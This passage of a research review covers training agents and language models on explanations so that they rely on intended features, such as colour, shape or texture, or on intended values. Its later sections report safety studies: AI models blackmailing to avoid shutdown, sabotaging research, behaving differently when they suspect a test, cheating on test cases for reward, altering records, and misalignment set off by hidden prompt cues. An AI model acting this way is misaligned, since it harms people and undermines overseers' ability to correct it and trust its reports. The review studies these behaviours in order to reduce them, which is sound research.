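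L_invariance = (1/g) Σᵢ (1/|𝒜|) Σₐ ‖Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)‖

Here fᵢ(s) is one of g blurred versions of the state s, 𝒜 is the set of actions, and Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value. The loss is zero if blurring the background does not change the agent's estimates.

The person needs to recognise a bad action and the objects relevant to it, but need not know the best action. For example, a passenger may not know the right steering angle but can still point to the stop sign. On a simple taxi game and four Atari games, Guan and colleagues report better results and over 30% fewer human signals than with good-or-bad judgements alone. Their method also did better than standard image alterations that ignore relevance, which suggests that the marks themselves matter. Comparing it with randomly placed marks would test this more strictly.

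### People who explain to themselves

The idea of training agents on explanations comes partly from psychology. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments in which people generalised better after explaining material to themselves, even when nobody told them whether their explanations were right. Chi and colleagues (1994) studied the effect on understanding, and Williams and Lombrozo (2010) studied it in category learning. Other work suggests that explaining encourages people to compare examples, which the odd-one-out game requires.

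Nam and McClelland (2021) found that people who could explain their solution to a reasoning problem were much more likely to have learned a strategy that generalised. Education, particularly in mathematics, was related to both abilities. Because this evidence is correlational, it does not show whether explaining improves learning or whether people explain well because they have understood.

The parallel with the agents is limited. In the self-explanation experiments, people produce explanations from what they already know and get no correction. The agent has to match a correct sentence supplied by the simulator, so its training is closer to instruction. People also know the language already, so a single explanation can be enough.

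### Where the explanations come from

The simulator in the odd-one-out game can generate a correct explanation for every choice because its programmers wrote the rule that assigns the reward. Once the template exists, it can produce as many explanations as the agent needs without further work. But this is possible only where somebody has already expressed the rule in code, and in that case the programmers could often change the training episodes to remove the confounding instead.

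People can explain tasks that nobody has formalised, and they can state both what they want and what causes what. Lampinen and colleagues suggest having them annotate recordings of an agent's past behaviour, but their agents learned from far more explanations than a person could write. Annotation may be more practical when the system asks about a specific gap in its understanding. In a user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a robot arm that was learning to carry a mug of coffee. The robot had an incomplete understanding of one requirement, such as keeping away from a laptop, and participants had to demonstrate what it was missing. They reported a low workload, though the researchers note that there was no time pressure. The participants also knew all four requirements in advance, which an annotator of a new task may not.

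A trained agent can pass on its experience too. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (2022), the best agent from a group produced lists of states, actions and their values, and 50 new agents learned from these lists. Their average performance improved because more of them found the best agent's policy. The paper warns that explanations from an agent that has not understood the task could mislead others. An agent that relied on a shortcut feature would presumably pass it on.

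Pretrained models are the easiest source of explanations for new environments. Lampinen and colleagues cite later work from their group (Tam and colleagues, 2022), in which representations from models trained on images and captions helped agents explore. Such a model might supply property explanations for objects in photographs or realistic scenes, but could fail on images unlike its training data, such as Atari frames. It may also lack information about the task's causal structure. In the confounded room, it could describe every object's colour, shape and texture, but the image would not show which of these properties the designer had in mind. Language models like those used by Shah, Cogill and colleagues can also write reasons for a judgement, but these reasons are useful only as far as the models' general knowledge applies to the case.

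For some problems, no source has a good explanation. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of protein structure prediction, where neural networks succeed although people understand the subject poorly. They suggest training agents to explain many tasks that people do understand, in the hope that the skill carries over to others. They also warn that some domains may be too complex for any simple explanation, and that forcing a system to follow one could make it perform worse. Predicting explanations as an auxiliary loss is less risky in this respect than imposing a strict constraint, because the policy can still use other features.

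## How explanations decide between perfectly confounded features

In the confounded room, an agent earns the full reward in every training episode whether it chooses by colour, shape or texture. Lampinen and colleagues used it to test whether explanations can determine which of the three an agent relies on. They trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. Agents in the colour group, for example, learned to predict the colour of each object they stood next to and, after a correct choice, that the object's colour was unique. All four groups had the same rooms and rewards.

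In the deconfounded test, three objects were each unique in a different way, and the fourth was a distractor. In both training and test, all four objects had the same type of position, so position was uninformative. The table shows how often agents chose each object in the test, as a mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Unique attribute of the chosen object | Agents without explanations | Agents with explanations of that attribute only |
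|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% ± 2.6 | 95.5% ± 0.9 |
| Shape | 24.2% ± 7.6 | 87.5% ± 2.9 |
| Texture | 15.4% ± 6.7 | 86.2% ± 0.9 |

The change is largest for texture, the attribute that agents without explanations used least. Agents still followed colour slightly more reliably than shape or texture when each was the attribute explained.

The agents without explanations preferred colour but did not rely on it alone, or they would have chosen the uniquely coloured object almost every time. They had apparently learned something about shape and texture too, possibly because some of the 19 colours look alike and a difference in shape is sometimes easier to notice. In the remaining 5% of their episodes, they chose the distractor or made no choice.

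### Why the explanations can separate the features

The target is always unique in colour, shape and texture, but these attributes combine freely across episodes. There are 1,254 combinations of the 19 colours, 11 shapes and 6 textures, so an agent that tried to predict the word "green" from an object's shape would usually be wrong. To predict it well, the network has to represent colour separately from shape. The whole result depends on the attributes combining freely, which Lampinen and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

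The explanations do not force the agent to compare colours. After a correct choice, the agent's memory contains the reward, and in this room a correct object always has a unique colour. The agent can therefore predict "Correct because it is uniquely green" just by recognising the colour of the object it chose, even if it found that object by its texture. The explanation loss makes the network represent colour, but the agent still has to use the reward to learn to look for the object with the unique colour.

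If the values instead never recombined, so that every green object was a solid triangle and every red one a striped pentagon, an agent trained on shape explanations could predict "triangle" by looking for green. The word would label the whole combination of attributes, and colour would probably be the easiest way to recognise it. In the deconfounded test, the agent would then probably choose by colour, whichever attribute the explanations had named.

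Lampinen and colleagues did not try this version, but the prediction follows from their agents starting with no knowledge of English. A network that had already learned the word "triangle" from other data might still separate the two. Partial recombination could also leave a shortcut for predicting the explanations. If colour and shape matched in 90% of objects, an agent could predict most shape words from colour, and simplicity bias might keep it doing so.

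### Testing the argument

The argument for why explanations determine the agent's choice has three steps:

1. Several features earn the same reward, so the reward does not decide between them.
2. Predicting explanations of one feature makes that feature easier for the policy to use.
3. Among features that earn the same reward, training builds the policy on the one that is easiest to use.

The researchers designed the room to guarantee step 1. In environments not designed this way, two features seldom coincide perfectly, so the reward provides some evidence about which one matters.

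Step 2 is plausible because an agent that predicts texture words well must have texture in its representation. But the agents in the grid world also learn to reconstruct the image, which encourages even those trained without explanations to retain some information about texture. The explanations would therefore have to make texture more prominent or easier to extract. This effect is unmeasured, since Lampinen and colleagues do not report how well each attribute could be decoded from their trained agents.

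Evidence for step 3 comes from networks whose representations did not change. In a 2024 study of easy and hard features, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of networks that had already learned both kinds. The label depended on both features, but only with some probability. The classifiers relied on the two features equally when both were weak predictors, but mainly on the easy one when both were strong. This bias should be strongest in the confounded room, where all three kinds of uniqueness predict the reward perfectly.

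Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the same step with reward instead of labels. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews, with higher reward for positive text if the prompt contained a target feature and for negative text if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and in training it always appeared with a spurious feature, the word "review" before the rating. To measure how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature, the researchers trained a classifier on that feature and counted the bits needed to transmit the classifier and its labels.

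Across several such tasks, the easier the target was to detect relative to the spurious feature, the more reward the trained model earned on prompts that contained only one of the two. Cruz and colleagues then added training prompts with the spurious feature alone. In one task, 1% of such prompts was enough for the model to stop following that feature. The rating task took 5%, and a task with a hard-to-detect target took 50%. The tasks use different pairs of features, which may also differ in other ways. The researchers also left out training runs that had not produced a good policy.

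These studies support step 3 but do not connect it to explanations. A direct test would train an agent's encoder and memory on explanations alone, freeze them, and then train a new policy with reward in the confounded room. If the policy followed the explained attribute, the representation alone would account for the effect.

### Agents that only imitate

If explanations work this way, trial and error should not be essential, because explanations could decide between the features under any training signal that leaves the choice open. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, repeated the experiment with *passive learning*, in which an agent learns from recorded data without acting during training. The recordings came from a hand-written expert policy, and the agents learned to predict both its actions and explanations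 of colour, shape or texture.

In the deconfounded test, the imitating agents again tended to choose the object that was unique in the attribute they had learned to explain. The researchers show this result in a graph, without a table of numbers, and describe the generalisation as nearly perfect. The result rules out the possibility that explanations work only by changing which objects an agent tries during training, since an imitator does not choose its own data. The expert's choices fit all three attributes, so they give the imitator no reason to prefer one.

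The researchers connect this result to language models, which learn much of what they know by predicting text written by others. That text often contains explanations of why something worked or failed. The researchers do not conclude that confounding is harmless to passive learners, and they note that human scientists still struggle with it in medical data.

### A cause or a preference?

In the confounded room, three groups of agents received the same rewards but learned three different rules. Nothing in the training data makes one of these rules right and the others wrong. The explanations gave the agents a preference, and whether this preference corresponds to a cause depends on what the person who wrote the explanations knew. So when Lampinen and colleagues describe their agents as disentangling "causally-confounded" features, this doesn't mean the agents discovered what causes the reward.

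Explanations can still help an agent learn about causes. The 2023 paper quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that a system remains limited to associations as long as it learns from data while "making no reference to the world outside the data". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide this reference. If the explainer knows from experiments that colour matters, an agent trained on colour explanations learns the right rule without doing the experiments, but it has to trust the explainer.

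The deconfounded test shows only which rule the agent follows at the end of training, so an agent with only a habit would pass it too. An agent that understood the cause could also revise its rule. One could test for this by giving the agent colour explanations, later making the reward depend on shape, and measuring how quickly the agent changed its choices.

### Why mistaken explanations should work as well

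Whoever writes the explanations therefore determines which feature the agents learn to use. Suppose the designer of the room wanted agents to choose by shape, but the person writing the explanations believed that colour mattered. The agents would receive the same training as the colour group and would choose the uniquely coloured object about 95% of the time. They would also earn the full reward throughout training, so their scores would not reveal the mistake.

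This follows from the existing results because the explanations in that case would be true but misleading. The target is the only green object, but the explanation leaves out that its shape is unique too. Lampinen and colleagues did not test explanations that were consistently false. If the simulator always wrote "red" for green objects and "green" for red ones, it would probably make no difference, since the agents start without English and would learn the swapped meanings. Random explanations do not steer the agents because nothing in the room predicts them.

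The explainer can choose only among features that are consistent with the reward. An explanation that named the type of position could not help an agent find the target here, since all four objects have the same type. If an explained feature led to wrong choices in training, the lost reward would discourage the agent from using it. It is an open question how much lost reward would outweigh a mistaken explanation.

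Experiments on language models given examples in a prompt test more closely whether an explanation can favour the wrong feature. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts with 16 labelled texts. Two features, such as whether a review was positive and whether it ended with an exclamation mark, predicted the labels equally well. In some prompts, each example included a sentence explaining its label by one of the features. The researchers then tested the models on texts in which the two features pointed to different labels.

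The table shows how often the models followed the intended feature, averaged over datasets. The default feature is the one the dataset's labels originally described, and the alternative is usually something shallower, such as length or punctuation. A model that followed both features equally often would score 50%. The prompts in the last column have no explanations, but some of their examples separate the features.

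| Model | Intended feature | Ambiguous examples only | With explanations | With examples that separate the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | Default | 39.5% | 53.9% | 52.4% |
| Original GPT-3 | Alternative | 46.9% | 61.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | Default | 59.1% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | Alternative | 30.5% | 64.3% | 51.6% |

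The explanations moved both models towards whichever feature they named, including shallow ones. In the last row, they had a larger effect than examples that separated the features. They were less effective when a model already strongly preferred another feature, and the model trained to follow instructions kept judging reviews by sentiment even when instructions or examples favoured punctuation. The averages for the default feature leave out the sentiment datasets because the models already preferred sentiment there. The tests, run in January 2023, did not change the models' weights, so they do not show how strongly the same explanations would affect a model during training.

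Explanations that do not fit the example have a different effect from mistaken ones that name the same wrong feature every time, because they give the model no consistent rule to follow. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that swapping explanations at random within a dataset lowered accuracy only modestly in some settings but sharply on several datasets. Explanations from an unrelated subject consistently lowered accuracy, though the models kept some of their ability.

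The grid-world experiment shows that explanations of one attribute can override the default preference in a room where all the explanations fit a few templates. It only suggests that explanations written by people would do the same in richer tasks. Results from supervised learning vary. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found that, on three datasets with strong spurious correlations, models trained on the true reasons for the labels did better on clean test data than models trained without them. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that the effect of training language models to write reasons depended on the kind of reason. Models trained to write free-flowing reasons were less robust than models trained to write plain statements of why the right answer was right, possibly because the two kinds of reason differed in length and in how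 closely they related to the answer.

### Language that resolves ambiguous demonstrations

Robots that learn from people face the same problem when they have to infer the reward itself. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a person demonstrates a task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. Many functions usually fit. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a mug on a path that keeps away from a laptop and passes close to a person. If the demonstrator adds "Stay away", the path and the instruction are each ambiguous alone, but together they most likely mean that the arm should stay away from the laptop.

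| Possible preference | Fits the path | Fits "Stay away" |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the person | yes | no |
| Stay away from the person | no | yes |
| Stay away from the table | no | yes |
| Stay away from the laptop | yes | yes |

Their method uses a language model to compare the demonstrated path with the shortest one and to write out what the instruction probably meant. A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. In the resulting mask, m_j is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it does not. The reward function r is a neural network, and training minimises

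L = L_demonstration + λ × Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

L_demonstration measures how poorly the reward function explains the demonstrations, ℓ is the instruction, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to number j. The second term penalises the network if changing an irrelevant number changes the reward, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty resembles the one Ross and colleagues applied to irrelevant pixels, except that a language model marks which numbers are irrelevant. The odd-one-out agent has to learn what "colour" means while it trains, whereas this method uses a language model that has already learned what words such as "laptop" mean.

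In simulation, a method that received the instruction only as an extra input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. When the instructions were ambiguous, the language model's suggestions included the intended meaning in 76.4% of cases, although this test covered only six preferences. Of the numbers the model marked as relevant, about 53% were relevant when it worked from the ambiguous instruction, 71% after it had clarified the instruction, and 79% when the instruction was clear from the start.

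When Hwang and colleagues deleted the unmarked numbers from the input, the language model's masks led to poor performance, since a wrong mask could remove something the reward depended on. Wrong masks did less harm with the penalty in the formula because the demonstrations could still outweigh it. On a real robot arm, Masked IRL chose movements with 59.4% less *regret* (reward lost compared with the best available movement) than the method without masks when the masks were correct, and 44.8% less when they came from the language model. An explanation is therefore safer if training can override it, but perfectly confounded data would contain no evidence against a wrong explanation.

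A predecessor of this method, which shares one author with it, needs no instruction. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) have a language model name the features needed to explain a demonstration, then use inverse reinforcement learning to weight them, and repeat the two steps. The language model's background knowledge replaces the explainer.

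A robot can also ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, models the probability of a demonstrated path τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to it while demonstrating. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ gives the path the same probability, so the robot cannot tell from the path whether the person doesn't care about the distance to the laptop or was busy keeping the mug upright. It therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names one of them ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.

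In a study with 12 people, demonstrations that followed such a question improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when it first showed participants its current behaviour. The gain is small, and the robot always named the right feature by design, so the effect of asking about the wrong one was not tested.

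Changing the scene can separate confounded features without a verbal explanation. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a case in which a laptop and a mug start out close together. When people corrected only the arm's movements, none of the models learned that the laptop mattered, and all of them associated the feature with the area around both objects' starting positions. When people moved the laptop away, one model, designed to represent relations between objects, learned a feature close to the true one. After the move, being near the laptop no longer coincides with being near the mug, so the learner can use the data to tell which object matters.

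## Training language models on the reasons for behaviour

Demonstrations of good behaviour can leave open which principles a language model should learn, just as the confounded room leaves open the choice between colour and shape. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns from conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie and has other similar tastes. The assistant could have these tastes because it values affordable things, favours American things, or simply likes certain cheeses. The conversations do not show which of these assistants the model should become, although the three would answer questions about cars or politics differently.

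Developers usually train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to predict the responses in example conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewards or penalises the model's own responses. Developers can add reasons at several points. In the table, x is the prompt, y is the behaviour and r is text giving the reason for y.

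| Where the reason appears | What training minimises | Does the model learn to produce the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| In the response, before the behaviour | −log p(r given x) − log p(y given x and r) | Yes |
| In documents read before fine-tuning | −log p(documents), then −log p(y given x) | Yes, as ordinary text |
| In the prompt | −log p(y given x and r) | No |

### Explanations before answers

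In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, an early test of training models to give reasons in their responses, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on four tasks with two possible answers each. They planted a shortcut in each task by choosing the 1,000 training examples so that an irrelevant cue always accompanied one answer. In one version, every offensive post was long and every harmless one was short. The other main cues were a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership of a cluster of similar texts, which a person would hardly notice. They trained some models to give only the answer and others to write a human annotator's explanation before the answer.

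The researchers then tested the models on ordinary examples, in which the cue no longer predicted the answer. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from training on data with the planted cues rather than on data without them.

| Task | Loss without explanations | Loss with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible of two sentences | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Checking a factual claim | 15.1 | 6.0 |
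| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| Recognising offensive posts | 11.2 | 4.7 |

The annotators did not have to know about the cue. They explained why a claim was true or why a post was offensive, whereas the masks of Ross and colleagues require someone to mark the features the model should not use. Explanations written by a language model also worked, and larger models benefited more.

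Explanations helped little when length was the planted cue for offensive posts. Accuracy was 50.4% without them and 53.4% with them, on a test where guessing gets 50%. When there was no planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4 points on three of the four tasks. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* found that learning to write reasons can make models more robust when training data are scarce, but tends to make them less robust when data are plentiful. Ludan and colleagues used only 1,000 examples per task, so their data may have been scarce enough for the method to help.

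### Teaching Claude why

In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published experiments on whether learning the reasons for behaviour also improves a model's conduct. The evaluation comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which placed models in simulations of fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model has access to company emails, which show that the person planning to shut it down is having an affair, information it could use for blackmail. The model misbehaved less when its output stated that it was being tested.

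Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three scenarios they call *honeypots*, which each offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. In these scenarios the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame somebody for a crime. For most of the experiments on training with reasons, they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

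The researchers first trained the model on situations very similar to the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots, collected responses to them, and used a language model judge to keep only the roughly 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. For a second version of the dataset, they gave the model an extra instruction when generating responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about its uncertainty. They removed this instruction before training. The assistant refused the unethical option in both versions, but was more likely to discuss the ethics of its decision in the second.

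| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, mostly good behaviour alone | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, with ethical deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The amount of data does not explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset. In these experiments, "reasoning" means the explanation the user can read. Claude's separate thinking mode was off.

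The more surprising result came from the advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to speed up their approval. The model never had to resist temptation itself in these data, but after training on them it resisted temptation in the honeypots as reliably as a model trained on 28 times as much test-like data.

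It also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that training on prompts close to the test did not improve results on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, rarely blackmailed anybody but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn to recognise a kind of test without adopting the principle behind it.

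To make the advice data, Claude first wrote a response under an instruction to follow its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Adding advice without this rewriting was not enough, since the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of cases. When the researchers left out a similar revision of the prompts instead, it misbehaved in 2%, which was within the margin of error of the full method's rate.

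The 19% result shows that the content of the responses matters a great deal, but not which part of it matters, because rewriting can improve the reasons, the advice and the tone all at once. The comparison between 15% and 3% has a similar problem, since the extra instructions could have changed more than the amount of deliberation. No condition paired good decisions with shuffled or irrelevant deliberation, which would have tested the regularisation hypothesis directly.

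Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues write that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, but give no figures. They used reinforcement learning in two other experiments. One added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to training conversations, which made misbehaviour in the honeypots fall somewhat faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. The other tested whether the benefits of earlier training last.

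Anthropic was testing its own models, mostly with its own evaluations. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in the original test, where Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases, but the models' training also changed in many other ways. In follow-up simulations, Anthropic found other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward if training encouraged this.

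### Documents before demonstrations

A model can also learn reasons before it sees any demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues generated articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AI characters who act well. The stories describe the characters' thoughts, so they can give the reasons for their actions. The researchers trained a model on these texts as if they were pretraining data, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. With a large collection of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the texts were not about blackmail.

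Training on the stories was partly meant to change how the model predicts an AI will behave. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations without tools, did not cover the workplace scenarios, so the model fell back on its pretraining data, which included many stories about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The training stories may therefore work by offering better characters to imitate, whether or not those characters explain themselves. The researchers are unsure which properties of the stories matter.

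Li and colleagues tested more directly whether documents can decide between principles. They call their method *model spec midtraining*, after the specification, or spec, in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. It has three stages:

1. The model goes through ordinary pretraining.
2. It trains on artificial documents that discuss the spec, including the reasons for its contents.
3. It trains on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

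In the cheese experiment, the researchers wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by the value of affordable things and the other by a liking for American ones. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

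This closely parallels the deconfounding experiment with explanations of colour, shape and texture. Identical demonstrations led to different choices because the models had been trained on documents that gave different reasons for them. The demonstrations also contributed to the effect. Li and colleagues tested models that had been trained on the documents but then received only general instruction training, and these followed the intended value less consistently than models that also trained on the cheese conversations.

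The researchers also applied the method to workplace scenarios in which an agent discovers that it may be replaced. They compared it with fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

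Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these last figures. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a given result, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. When Qwen3-32B was trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations that included written reasoning, it did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions showed close to zero misbehaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that the documents' advantage may not survive large amounts of reasoning training, and that finding out would require a harder test. They used a single training seed for the comparison across data sizes.

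A further experiment varied the spec while holding the amount of training text constant. One spec stated five rules, a second added the reasons for them, and a third, as long as the second, added more detailed sub-rules instead. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the reasons were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, this occurred in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. Because the two longer specs were the same length, this is better evidence than the comparisons on Claude that the content of the reasons matters. Several researchers worked on both projects, so the evidence is not independent, but outsiders can repeat the experiment on the same open models.

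It is uncertain how long such effects last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one version of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that associated concern for animals with good outcomes, and another on questions and answers with a similar message. They then trained both further on unrelated instructions. The table shows scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare.

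| Unrelated training examples | After documents | After questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row is not a fair comparison of formats, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. But the second column shows a fall that does not depend on that comparison, with most of the benefit disappearing after a modest amount of unrelated training.

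Kutasov and colleagues found the opposite when they put four versions of a smaller Claude model through the same reinforcement learning. Three of the versions had first been trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterwards. However, the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The order of training may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on their documents after it had learned to follow instructions, and they suggest this as one reason their result differs from those of other studies.

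### A reason in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* limits what a model learns from bad behaviour by giving a reason for that behaviour. A model trained on programs that cheat, by returning the expected answer to a test case without solving the problem, will cheat as well. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, left such programs unchanged but added an instruction to each training prompt, asking for code that works only on the given test case. The instruction explains the cheating as something the user wanted. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model cheated less than one trained without the instruction.

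Even when every training example was a cheat, two of the four instructions tested left a Qwen model writing more correct programs than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the programming language C#, worked much less well, so the content of the instruction mattered, not just the change of prompt between training and use.

The method also worked on a planted shortcut. Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews that were always favourable if they mentioned ambience and never favourable otherwise. The researchers reversed this relation in the test. A training instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. An instruction that named the wrong subject, such as food, did much worse. Whoever writes the instruction must therefore know the shortcut, which was not necessary with the explanations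 used by Ludan and colleagues.

This may work because the request reduces the error that training has to correct. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model would cheat 5% of the time by default and 80% of the time when asked to. If training treats cheating as a single choice, the error on an example of cheating is 0.95 without the request and 0.2 with it. The request already makes cheating likely, so there is less pressure to change the default. In four of the five settings where Wichers and colleagues checked, instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better against learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

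An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues fits the same account in reverse. They placed an instruction to stop at nothing before highly aligned responses, which made those responses less expected, and report that training then reduced misbehaviour further. But the account is incomplete, because some instructions protected the Qwen model even though none of them made it cheat before training. Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better against a habit of agreeing with users' wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

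Inoculation is especially relevant to misbehaviour that spreads beyond the task a model was trained on. In *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, a model trained only to write insecure code begins to give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis. A second paper on inoculation, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model on insecure code under the instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Without that instruction the model behaved normally, but it had still learned the misbehaviour, which returned under the prompt "You are evil" and, to some degree, under "You write secure code".

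*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on three datasets. Prompts similar in form to the inoculating one could set off misbehaviour even if they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The researchers also retested a dataset in which users say they want insecure code for teaching. The original study had found no wider misbehaviour in models trained on this dataset, but GPT-4.1 trained on it did misbehave once the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

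Inoculation creates a confounded feature of its own. In training, bad behaviour always comes with one kind of prompt, so the model can associate it with the prompt's meaning, form or topic. The designers want the model to use the meaning, but nothing in the data requires this. Ordinary tests can miss the problem because they lack the cue that triggers the behaviour. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 25% when prompted to format its answers like Python code.

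These results come from supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model that cheats for reward would learn from its own cheating. Wichers and colleagues propose letting the model respond to the ordinary prompt and then training it as if the prompt had asked for the cheat. Dubiński and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, report that Anthropic has already used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models. In reinforcement learning, the instruction can permit the model to exploit the reward, so that it does not learn to treat its cheating as the behaviour of a bad assistant.

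Production training of this kind probably uses responses that the model wrote itself, including its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each of these two conditions in supervised training, but did not test reinforcement learning itself. Both conditions generally reduced the misbehaviour that cues could trigger, but neither eliminated it.

### How this differs from an auxiliary loss

In the odd-one-out agent, separate heads predict the explanation and choose the action. A language model built in the same way would minimise −log p(y given x) − c × log p(r given x), where x is the prompt, y is the behaviour, r is the reason and c is the weight of the explanation loss. When the reason is part of the response, the loss has the same second term with c equal to 1, but the first term becomes −log p(y given x and r) because the model writes the reason before the behaviour. The model can therefore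 use its explanation when it acts, which the odd-one-out agent cannot. None of the experiments on Claude removed the explanation at test time to separate this effect from the effect of learning to predict the explanation.

Documents are a closer match. The model learns to predict them, which changes the weights its later behaviour depends on, and it doesn't need them afterwards. It also trains on them first, when a change in the representation has the most influence, judging by the two-feature classifier. But Li and colleagues measured behaviour, so it remains open whether the documents made the intended value easier to extract from the network's representation.

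Reasons in the prompt are input, not prediction targets. The nearest equivalent in the odd-one-out game is the control that gave the agent explanations as input, which did not help. Unlike that agent, a pretrained language model can already interpret most of an instruction. All three methods rely on this ability, so the wording of a reason matters more than it did for the agent. For example, a language model given the reason that affordable things are bad would learn a different value.

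### Stated reasons and actual behaviour

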